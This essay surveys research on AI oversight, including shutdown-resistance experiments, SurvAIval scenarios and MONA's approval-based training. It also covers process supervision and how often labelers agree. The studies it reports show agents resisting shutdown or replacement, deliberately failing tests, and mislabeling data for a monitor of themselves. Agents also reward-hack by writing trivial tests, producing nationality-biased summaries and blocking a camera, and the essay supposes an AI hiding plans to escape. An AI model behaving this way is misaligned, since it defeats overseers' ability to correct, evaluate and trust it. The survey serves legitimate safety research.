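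In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a Google DeepMind team argued for the first reading of Palisade's test. The models had instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, but nobody had told them which mattered more. On this view, the models were trying to do what the user had asked and chose the wrong instruction.

Anscombe's account of intention suggests a way to decide between the two. If someone does P in order to achieve Q, learning that P won't achieve Q should matter to them. A man who pumps only to fill the tank has no reason to continue once he learns that the pipe is broken. We can't rely on a model's answer to the question "Why?", but we can change the situation so that resisting shutdown no longer serves one of the possible purposes, and see whether the model still resists.

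The DeepMind team did this with its own version of Palisade's test. It ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of these situations:

| Situation | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown during the math, with no instruction about it | 7% |
| Instruction in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
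| Shutdown only after the math is finished | 100% |

The team counted the model as failing to comply if it did anything except immediately ask for the next problem, including looking at a file or trying to submit its answers early. The first figure, 93%, is therefore not the rate at which the model sabotaged the shutdown.

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a survival motive. A model that cared about its survival should resist most when it faces replacement and still resist after finishing its work. Gemini did neither, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, over 500 runs each.

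The model's written reasoning supports the same interpretation. After the shutdown warning, it would state that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. In a third of its failures to comply in the first situation, it also raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. In the second situation, where there were fewer failures, it did so in 89% of them.

Several people who commented on the study weren't persuaded that the instructions fully explained the AI's behavior. One thought the original wording was clear enough, and argued that if you were taking a math quiz and had been told to let anyone take your pen, you wouldn't hide the pen. A member of the team replied that an escape room is a better comparison. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, many players will assume that the real puzzle is how to get around that rule.

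Another commenter argued that the team had explained the behavior without making it less worrying. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it is still running, so a capable one may resist shutdown to complete its task, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. On this view, the instruction that produced full compliance showed only that an explicit order could outweigh such reasoning, not that the reasoning was absent. The team agreed that the instruction's wording might fail in other settings and that a mild preference for survival was possible. But it thought a goal that people can override with a sentence is much less dangerous than one that persists across tasks.

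Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance in its tests but did not eliminate it. Its researchers attribute the behavior largely to unfinished tasks, so the two groups disagree less than headlines about "survival" might suggest. For the 2025 math test, the evidence favors "it was trying to finish the task" over "it was trying to survive".

That conclusion may not hold for newer models. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person hands the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept being shut down, restricted or replaced. Some scenarios were paired so that the decision stayed the same but who would bear the consequences changed. In one pair, an agent taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, and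 in 5% when it would not. In another, an agent labeling data to train a lie detector mislabeled deceptive examples in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor someone else.

Two other pairs suggest that agents resist for the sake of the task or other people. An agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent (51%). Newer models therefore seem to act in both ways, and the same behavior can have different explanations in different scenarios.

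### Mental-state words

The dispute over shutdown is part of a larger one about words such as "wants", "knows" and "pretends". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, criticizes research on AI scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers who had raised the apes saw sentences in their signing, but a careful review of the recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

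Part of the criticism concerns cover stories. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and sometimes recommends one and sometimes the other. Nobody would be alarmed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many shutdown experiments have the same structure, in which a model goes back and forth between two conflicting instructions, and that the results sound frightening because one of the instructions is about shutdown. The comparison fits the DeepMind results well but the *SurvAIval* pairs less well, because in those pairs the decision stays the same and the agent's behavior changes with who is affected.

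They also object to mental-state language that goes further than the experiment supports. One study found that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and its title said that models "often know when they are being evaluated". Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. They note that another paper uses the word "pretending" 137 times to describe a model, although pretending requires a stable identity that the pretender sets aside. They instead compare the model to an actor playing a gangster, whose character's willingness to break someone's kneecaps reveals little about what the actor wants.

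The actor comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. People who use a chatbot deal almost entirely with one character, the helpful assistant. If that character reliably acts on certain goals, describing those goals is a good way to predict what it will do. And if it deletes someone's files, the harm to that person is much the same even if only the character wanted to delete them.

Some questions can't be asked without words for mental states. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. A false statement doesn't count unless it is made with that aim, so a researcher who refuses to discuss aims can't study strategic deception. The three also acknowledge that attributing beliefs and goals to models is hard. We can usually guess what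 an animal wants, such as food or safety, and work out from its behavior what it believes, but we are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs.

They recommend the kind of comparison the shutdown researchers used. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit becomes the better explanation. Summerfield and colleagues also praise experiments with good comparisons, including the one they criticize for its use of "pretending". The disagreement between the two papers is therefore less about evidence than about how freely to use such words before that evidence exists.

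Defining a term by behavior solves only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues use "self-preservation" for any behavior that prevents, delays or reverses an agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and make no claim about intent. By this definition, it occurred in 26.4% of runs. But in 43% of the cases for one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent handed the decision back to the human, which counted as a delay because the human had already delegated it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be reasonable. An overseer who read "the agent showed self-preservation" probably wouldn't picture an agent asking the human to decide.

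### Two opposite mistakes

Overseers can see an intention where there is none, or miss one that exists. Descriptions that include a purpose in the verb, such as "sabotaged", "schemed" or "lied", make the first mistake more likely, because a reader can't accept the description without also accepting the purpose. "The agent renamed the shutdown script" leaves open why the agent did it. The chairman experiments suggest that naming a harmful side effect also encourages readers to see an intention, even when the verb is neutral.

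Low-level descriptions make the second mistake more likely. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarize loan applications, with rewards that favored certain nationalities and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. Each summary looks only slightly harsh on its own, so a reviewer would have to compare many of them to see the discrimination. Even then, the pattern might be a trained reflex rather than a plan. *What do I think you're doing?* found that people who describe another person's action by its details also tend to credit that person with less thought, so a reviewer who reads only an AI's commands may not think to ask about their purpose.

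Overseers can also miss a purpose by explaining an action as "only a glitch" or "only playing a role". The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro describes a "mimicry trap", in which people concede that a machine, an animal or a member of a disfavored group has done something intelligent, but dismiss it as imitation. His subject is intelligence, but people can dismiss signs of intention in the same way. If overseers treat every instance of resistance as role-play, no behavior could show them that an agent had a goal of its own.

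*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched for real cases of AI scheming, had its automated classifier treat uncertain cases as ordinary errors. A coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete, for example, may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. This rule reduces the number of accidents counted as scheming, but it also misses some real cases. The study also notes that misunderstanding becomes a less plausible explanation for some behavior as models become more capable.

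An overseer can often decide whether to allow a command without knowing the agent's purpose, since deleting the wrong files does the same damage whether or not the agent means to. The purpose matters more for preventing a repeat. In *SurvAIval*, telling agents that they faced restriction instead of permanent deletion reduced the cases in which they cited their own fate from 10% of runs to 3%, but the cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases in which agents cited the task and left the others unchanged. A developer who misreads the purpose may therefore choose a remedy that has no effect.

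## The unit of action in approval-based training

Overseers would have less need to guess an agent's purpose if its only purpose were to do what they would approve of. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed such an agent in 2014. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after perhaps a few hours of thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this approval-directed behavior. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, does whatever it expects will bring about some outcome.

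The overseer rates only a small sample of actions, and the agent learns to predict the ratings of the rest. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano sketches a system that carries out about 99% of its actions without review. A second AI system looks at the others and can challenge them. If it challenges an action, a person reads a description of the proposed action and scores it, with help from as many AI assistants as they need.

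An approval-directed agent can't benefit from abilities its overseer doesn't recognize. In chess, it would play the move the overseer thinks best, even if it could see a stronger one. But Christiano expects its mistakes to be less dangerous. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will probably do careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work hard against its users.

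The rating scale also affects what the agent chooses. Suppose the agent must choose between a long detour and a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects the overseer to know whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives 1 to the better choice and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent risks its passengers' lives to save time. The overseer could prevent this by giving 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to the detour and 0 to a collapse. Crossing would still have an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent would take the detour.

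### Actions too small or too large to judge

An agent can't seek approval for everything its computer does. A program copies data from one part of the processor to another because that is its next instruction. If the agent first had to predict whether its overseer would approve of the copying, that prediction would also involve copying data, and each of those copies would need its own prediction. Christiano concludes that approval makes no sense at this level. A programmer can approve of the program as a whole, and the computer then runs it.

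Even without this regress, the overseer could not usefully rate such small actions. Suppose the agent asks whether to write the number 7 to memory location 48,213. The same instruction could help sort a list of names or switch off an alarm, so the rating would be an average over everything a program might be doing by writing there. Small physical movements pose the same problem. In Christiano's example, engineers can train a drone on how well it flies much more easily than they can get it to explain why a particular motor command was right.

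Judging whole outcomes is hard for the opposite reason. Christiano points out in *Abstract approval-direction* that a possible future may span billions of years and contain societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. People would have to become much wiser and settle most of their questions about what they value before they could say how good such a future is. He argues that an overseer judging an action needs to know only what the agent knows.

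Christiano's example is an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence and time to think. This is much less work than evaluating the future, but it becomes difficult when the agent knows more than the overseer. Christiano hopes AI assistants can close this gap, but describes whether they can as a key open question.

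### Whether approved steps add up

Christiano also considers applying approval to each step of an agent's thinking. An agent that cares only about the rating of its final action might search for actions that its overseer would mistakenly approve of. If the agent also chose each step of its thinking by asking what the overseer would approve of, it wouldn't begin that search, because the overseer would disapprove of it. This assumes that steps the overseer rates highly will add up to behavior the overseer approves of. Christiano thinks they will if the overseer is coherent.

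Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove a result that shows what coherence would have to mean. Write V*(s) for the most that anyone could achieve starting from situation s. Suppose that the overseer rates each action by

rating = immediate reward + expected value of V*(next situation)

An agent that takes the highest-rated action at every step will then do as well as possible overall, without planning ahead. The ratings must all come from a single estimate of how good the rest of the task can be. The proof doesn't apply if the overseer judges different steps by different standards.

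People often do this. In the 1981 paper that contains the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to look at two decisions together and then choose an option in each.

- Decision 1: (A) a sure gain of $240, or (B) a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
- Decision 2: (C) a sure loss of $750, or (D) a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

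In the first decision, 84% took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. Most people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it to escape a certain loss, and each choice seems reasonable on its own. The researchers then added up the amounts for two of the combinations and asked another 86 students to choose between them.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance | Chose it as two decisions | Chose it as one decision |
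|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | Win $240 | Lose $760 | 73% | 0% |
| B and C | Win $250 | Lose $750 | 3% | 100% |

Choosing B and C leaves a person $10 better off than choosing A and D, whether they win or lose. Nobody who saw the combined outcomes chose A and D, but nearly three quarters of the first group had picked that pair when making one decision at a time. A version with real money produced a similar pattern.

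This doesn't refute Christiano's claim, which is only about coherent overseers, but it suggests that many human overseers aren't coherent. An agent trained on the first group's choices would learn to take A and then D, and someone checking the ratings individually would find nothing odd about either. The students missed the conflict even though they had seen both decisions before answering. An overseer who approves two steps hours apart is less likely to notice it.

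Overseers could solve the problem here by rating combinations, but ten two-option decisions have 1,024 combinations. The loss was also small, and because the researchers designed the gambles to produce it, we can't infer from the experiment how often an agent's real decisions conflict in this way.

Even a coherent overseer can go wrong if the steps depend on one another and the descriptions leave that out. For example, an agent asks to delete the backup on a laptop because there is a copy on the server. Later it asks to delete the server copy because there is a backup on the laptop. Each request is reasonable on its own, so the overseer needs the history of the task to know to refuse the second. Christiano says it is unclear how to analyze a system built from approval-directed parts, or how the properties of the parts relate to those of the whole.

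### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximize its total reward over a task. A step that earns nothing by itself is still reinforced if high rewards follow. This teaches agents to plan, but it can also teach them to cheat in several steps, for example by covering a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have caught. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to prevent such cheating. Most of their experiments use Google's Gemini models.

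Under MONA, the reward for a step is its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to, and training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps. So even if the overseer doesn't recognize a trick that would earn reward later, the agent gains nothing by preparing it unless the preparation already looks like a good idea to the overseer.

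In the first of three test environments, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which is graded by those tests. Another language model rewards the tests for being correct, but doesn't check whether they cover the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to exploit this. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward, but did better on tests it hadn't written.

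The slanted loan summaries mentioned earlier came from the second environment, where the model summarizes each application and then decides on it from that summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while their finances predict it only 70% of the time. The model gets +1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

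Ordinary training exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the penalty for mentioning nationality. One summary said that a Welsh woman's debts were very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary said she had very little disposable income. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the game ends when the camera detects the box there. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in data released with the original MONA paper, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and the intended behavior 7.7% of the time. With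 MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

In the two language-model environments, both methods received exactly the same feedback, so the difference came from whether training passed later rewards back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but none of the three environments used approval from people. Language models and automatic scores supplied it in the first two, and in the third it was calculated from the intended behavior. The experiments therefore don't show how well MONA works with human approval, which can be inconsistent in the way Tversky and Kahneman found.

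The benefit also disappears when approval depends on results. In one version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model being trained learned to write summaries that swayed the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer who waits to see how a step turns out before approving it may bring back the cheating that MONA is meant to prevent.

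Heath replaced the calculated approval in the grid with approval learned from examples. One small model estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behavior, another how likely it was to belong to the cheating, and the agent's reward was the difference. The best run never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't yet say whether learned approval is safe or just too weak to teach the agent much.

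Even when MONA works, it can keep an AI from learning good actions that its overseers don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that expert commentators took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who didn't understand the move wouldn't have approved it, so an AI trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may be unable to follow. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking (behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want).

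### How long a step should be

MONA does not protect against cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, a model could, in one step, write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. An agent also has a reason to make each step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they think single steps are easier to judge and do less harm. They advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size an agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous.

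A closely related choice, tested in the grid, is the horizon, the limited number of steps over which training passes rewards back. With accurate approval, the agent did the right thing at a horizon of one. With random errors in the approval, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. At still longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Poor approval can therefore push a developer toward a longer horizon, where cheating is more likely.

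The safe range of horizons depends on how complicated the cheating is. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon without learning to cheat. Outside a toy environment, a developer doesn't know how many steps the easiest trick takes and has to guess cautiously. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring better results. In one example constructed for the paper, an agent looking one step ahead scores 91 and one looking two steps ahead scores −91, because the path that looks better after two steps ends worse.

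Steps can also be too short, as came up in the discussion of a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*. A reader asked how the method would work for an agent that uses a computer. One of the developers replied that if a step is a single click, the overseer should judge much larger units of perhaps 100 such actions. A unit of that size would have covered the whole visit to the Philadelphia police page. He also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each step, such as the page that opens after a click, because this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

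The developer thought even a careless overseer could train a usable agent. Suppose the agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer mistakenly approves a click on "Menu". The overseer can see what has happened so far, so they will next approve going back, and then clicking "Book". The agent may waste some time, but it still gets the table. This argument is plausible for actions the agent can undo, but it doesn't cover those it can't, such as a mistaken click that sends a message to the police.

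### Hidden thinking inside a step

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questions whether judging steps amounts to judging a process. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), he imagines asking an AI to design a cheaper laser sensor for cars. The AI thinks, prints a proposed step, carries it out, and then repeats the cycle. Each printed step is the outcome of thinking that nobody can see, even though the sequence looks like a process. Calling this "process-based", he writes, is "almost a shell game". The AI could spend its hidden time planning an escape and then print whatever step would help it get out.

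Byrnes later decided that he had misunderstood the version he was criticizing, which he had learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In Karnofsky's version, the AI can think for hours in ways that no human can follow, as long as it can't affect the outside world while thinking. When it proposes a real action, such as sending an email, people sometimes judge the proposal before anything happens. Training then adjusts only the thinking since the previous step. One of MONA's developers has confirmed that MONA is the same idea.

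This version has a more modest aim. Suppose an AI does slightly better at its task by gaining money or influence without anyone noticing. Ordinary training would reinforce that behavior, and the AI might become bolder. Training that doesn't use the action's results can't reinforce the action for having worked. Byrnes agrees that the method solves this problem. He also accepts Karnofsky's argument that training an AI to make its proposals look better than they are, though undesirable, is unlikely to produce one that escapes human control.

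Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about what an AI might learn from its hidden thinking. To produce proposals that score well, an AI has to plan, invent strategies and predict how its reviewers will respond. Byrnes thinks it could come to care about the future beyond the next review, because its score depends partly on what the reviewers expect to happen later. Training wouldn't remove this preference as long as it kept leading to good proposals. Karnofsky agrees that this could happen, but considers it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding an AI for unintended results.

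Byrnes's stronger objection is about usefulness. Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes to email a bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory tempers its steel at. This may be the right question, but a reviewer who hasn't worked on the design can't tell. Because the AI optimizes only for the reviewer's score, the project advances only if the reviewer can pick this proposal out of perhaps a million similar ones. Cutting the work into small steps doesn't reduce how much of the project the reviewer has to understand, and they may need that understanding more often.

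The problem is worse when an action is meant to gather information. If the AI asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the reviewer can't check whether it is unsure, only judge whether an AI in its position might be.

MONA's developers partly answer this objection by noting that the overseer can ask the agent for an explanation, use AI assistants or even commission research before approving a step. In their experiments, the method also improved real performance on the separate programming tests. But those tasks had only two steps and needed little background knowledge, so they don't show whether a reviewer could judge the question about the bolts. One commenter on the MONA post argued that the alternative is worse, because an AI can more easily fool a person about the result of several weeks' work than about one step. That may be true even if Byrnes is right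 about the method's drawback.

Byrnes returned to approval-directed agents in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), this time more hopefully. Building on a 2018 post by Abram Demski, he distinguishes an agent that wants a high rating in the future from one that judges its plans by what the overseer thinks now. The first might brainwash its overseer into rating it highly. The second would reject that plan because the present overseer would be appalled by it.

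Byrnes compares this to pride. Someone who admires an honest friend may want the friend's approval, but wouldn't enjoy getting it through a lie, because they would imagine the friend disapproving while they were still planning the lie. He thinks this suggests that a generally intelligent mind can work this way.

Here the unit of approval is a single thought, which brings back the difficulty of very small actions. Byrnes notes that even one person considers millions of plans a year, far too many for an overseer to rate, so the AI would need a learned imitation of the overseer inside it. He has no solution for cases where the imitation and the real overseer disagree. The imitation would also lack any knowledge that the overseer lacks, so it couldn't judge a physics idea the overseer had never heard of. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explaining new ideas in terms that the imitation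 understands. Another asked what would correct the imitation if its approval drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that the post contained no plan for aligning AI and that he was still looking for one.

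## Judging reasoning one step at a time

Most current models write out at least some of their reasoning, and a person can judge that line by line, though nobody can rate a model's hidden thoughts. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, argues for judging reasoning this way. Ought was a research organization that built Elicit, an AI assistant for reading scientific papers.

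Stuhlmüller and Byun start from the observation that people often trust things they have never seen work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood each module and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI systems to earn trust in the same way. Designers would divide a long task into short pieces that each make sense on their own, then train the AI on each piece with human examples or feedback. If the task is to decide whether to take iron supplements, one piece might be "Was this study a randomized trial?" A person can check the answer in a few minutes without knowing whether the supplements work.

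Judging reasoning one step at a time would make AI more useful for tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as a thirty-year forecast. It should also make AI safer, because a system trained on a measure of success may learn to corrupt that measure, while a system built from checked pieces has less incentive to do so.

This approach works only if the task can be divided, which Ought calls the fundamental problem. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected commercial pressure against it, because developers can nearly always improve a system's score by training all the pieces together on the final result. The pieces then gradually lose their separate meanings. They noted that this had already happened with image and language systems.

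### From verdicts to a reward model

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school math problems. Labelers saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and picked out the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step gave incorrect information or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. All the steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. The researchers then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the label after each step, so that it could score new solutions without a person.

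Without a reward model, training on final answers and training on worked solutions led to similar rates of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% contained a reasoning error after training on final answers, compared with 11.4% after training on worked solutions. For example, a check of the final answer would pass a solution that correctly gave 12 as the number of face masks a man uses every two days, even though its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

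Reward models reduced these errors a lot, and the kind of label they were trained on mattered less than one might expect. When a reward model picked the best of 96 solutions, the error rate fell from 11.4% to 3.5% with step labels and to 4.4% with final-answer labels. The predictions of the reward model trained on final-answer labels matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that math may be unusual because bad steps rarely lead to right answers, whereas manipulating a user can easily lead to a good rating.

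*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers at an OpenAI contractor marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative one. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems. On recent science and math exams it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both methods. In that experiment, the large step-trained reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

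Two features of these experiments limit what they show about oversight. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well on it, although OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), says that the method directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. The labelers also knew the right answer, so they could tell when a solution had failed and look for the mistake, which someone reviewing an agent's plan usually can't do.

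People now supply fewer of the labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes two automatic methods. In the simpler one, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. The other method uses a tree search to explore possible continuations. Both score a step by its results, so a false step such as "there are 2 days in a day" would score well if the model usually went on to reach the right answer, 12.

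*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when developers apply step-level reward models to agents, they often can't tell whether a single action is right, so they estimate this from the task's outcome. Some of what is called process supervision is therefore partly outcome supervision, with the same risk of cheating. The same paper argues that a model trained to judge steps can be gamed just like one trained to judge results, so it uses fixed checks written in code instead. Other researchers have trained step judges with formal verification tools.

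### Who decides what a step is

The boundaries between steps mostly come from formatting. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line to make the steps easier to separate. *OpenR* (2024) marks the end of each step with a special symbol. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of labeled agent runs, counts each message from the agent as one step, including any tool calls. How much goes into a step therefore depends on when the model starts a new line or ends a message.

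This could become a problem if developers train the model on the scores. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Suppose the reward model gives every sound step a probability of 0.98. A solution written in 10 lines scores 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, while the same solution written in 40 lines scores about 0.45. Unless the reward model is more confident about smaller steps, the model will learn to write long lines, which are harder to check.

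Other ways of combining step scores create different incentives. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the lowest score, which would be 0.98 for both versions. Averaging the scores rewards an agent for padding its work with easy steps or for giving up early. Fan and colleagues found that, of their five agents, the one that completed the fewest tasks had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to stop before its mistakes accumulated.

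Labeling instructions can also favor small steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses instructions that count a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, even if the step is true. A model trained on such labels should write reasoning that is easy to follow, but it will also learn to avoid correct ideas that are hard to verify.

The instructions also have to say what happens after a mistake. Imagine that an agent booking a trip (1) reads the request, (2) finds the timetable, (3) misreads the date, (4) books a train for the wrong day, (5) books a hotel for the same wrong day and (6) correctly answers a separate question about luggage. Four projects would label this run in four ways:

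| Labeling rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after the first major mistake is wrong (Uesato) | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Stop at the first mistake (Lightman) | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | – | – | – |
| Later steps are wrong if they depend on the mistake (Fan) | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Judge each step given the ones before it (*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision*) | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

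The last rule suits a logic exercise, where the aim is to find the faulty inference. An overseer who applied it to permission prompts would approve the wrong train.

There is little evidence on how step size affects human labels, since neither Uesato's team nor Lightman's had people label the same solutions cut into larger and smaller pieces. One of the closest results is about an automated judge. When Uesato and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best option after every step, instead of choosing among whole solutions, they got 1 to 2 percentage points more wrong answers, possibly because a step's weakness sometimes becomes clear only in the lines that follow.

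Sheshanarayana and Goli found a drop in correct verdicts when they merged several operations into one. But merging also hid what was in the operations, so the test can't separate the effect of a larger step from the effect of missing information.

### How often labelers agree

Published agreement figures come from labelers the researchers had already selected. Lightman and colleagues admitted only people who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their training data because it came from labelers who often disagreed with others or involved ambiguous problems.

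Even then, people can agree on most solutions without agreeing on any errors. Two raters checked the reasoning in solutions where Uesato's most accurate model got the right answer. At least one rater found an error in 6.8% of the solutions, but both found one in 0.0%. The paper's headline error rate of 3.4% is the average of these two numbers. The raters agreed on about 93% of the solutions, but only because neither found an error in them. For the model with the most reasoning errors, at least one rater found an error in 31.7% of solutions and both did in 7.9%, which is only a quarter of the solutions that either had flagged.

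Researchers use a statistic called Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 93% agreement on Uesato's best model corresponds to a kappa of roughly zero.

Agreement on agent steps looks much higher. Fan and colleagues had two people label each of 8,509 steps, and the two labelers agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.767. This is surprising because the pilot studies had found many steps in complex tasks ambiguous. However, labelers in the main study saw official solutions and suggested labels from three AI models, though they were told to check every step themselves. Fan and colleagues argue that people weren't just copying, since the final human labels matched those of any one model only 67% to 72%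 of the time. But two unsure people are still more likely to choose the same label when they see the same suggestions.

Agreement may also depend on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared one AI model's step labels with those of stronger models, for a system that thinks, searches for documents and answers questions. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning, where the labelers had to decide whether a passage added "new useful information". The reasoning figure is rough because only 10% of the steps checked were reasoning. The researchers also labeled 50 runs themselves and agreed with the original AI labels 84% of the time. If people disagree about reasoning as much as these models did, a reward model trained on their labels would learn little about which reasoning is good.

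### Valid steps, wrong conclusion

Labelers can agree perfectly about every step and still miss a mistake. Suppose a manager in Berlin asks an agent to run a two-hour sales report after the night's database maintenance and have it ready by 6:00. The agent writes:

1. Maintenance ends at 3:00, so the report can start at 3:30.
2. The report takes two hours, so it will finish at 5:30.
3. It is due at 6:00, so it will be ready on time.

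Each line follows from the ones before it and from the numbers the agent was given. But the maintenance log uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), while the manager meant Berlin time. In summer, 6:00 in Berlin is 4:00 UTC, so the report will be an hour and a half late. A two-hour report could not start after the maintenance and still meet the deadline, and the agent should have said so.

Cutting the reasoning into finer steps wouldn't help. A reviewer could split the third line into "5:30 is earlier than 6:00" and "so the report will be on time", and approve both. The mistake is the unstated assumption that both times are in the same time zone. If the agent had to list its assumptions, the reviewer could mark this one wrong. Someone who looked only at the result would also find the problem easily, but only after the manager had missed the report.

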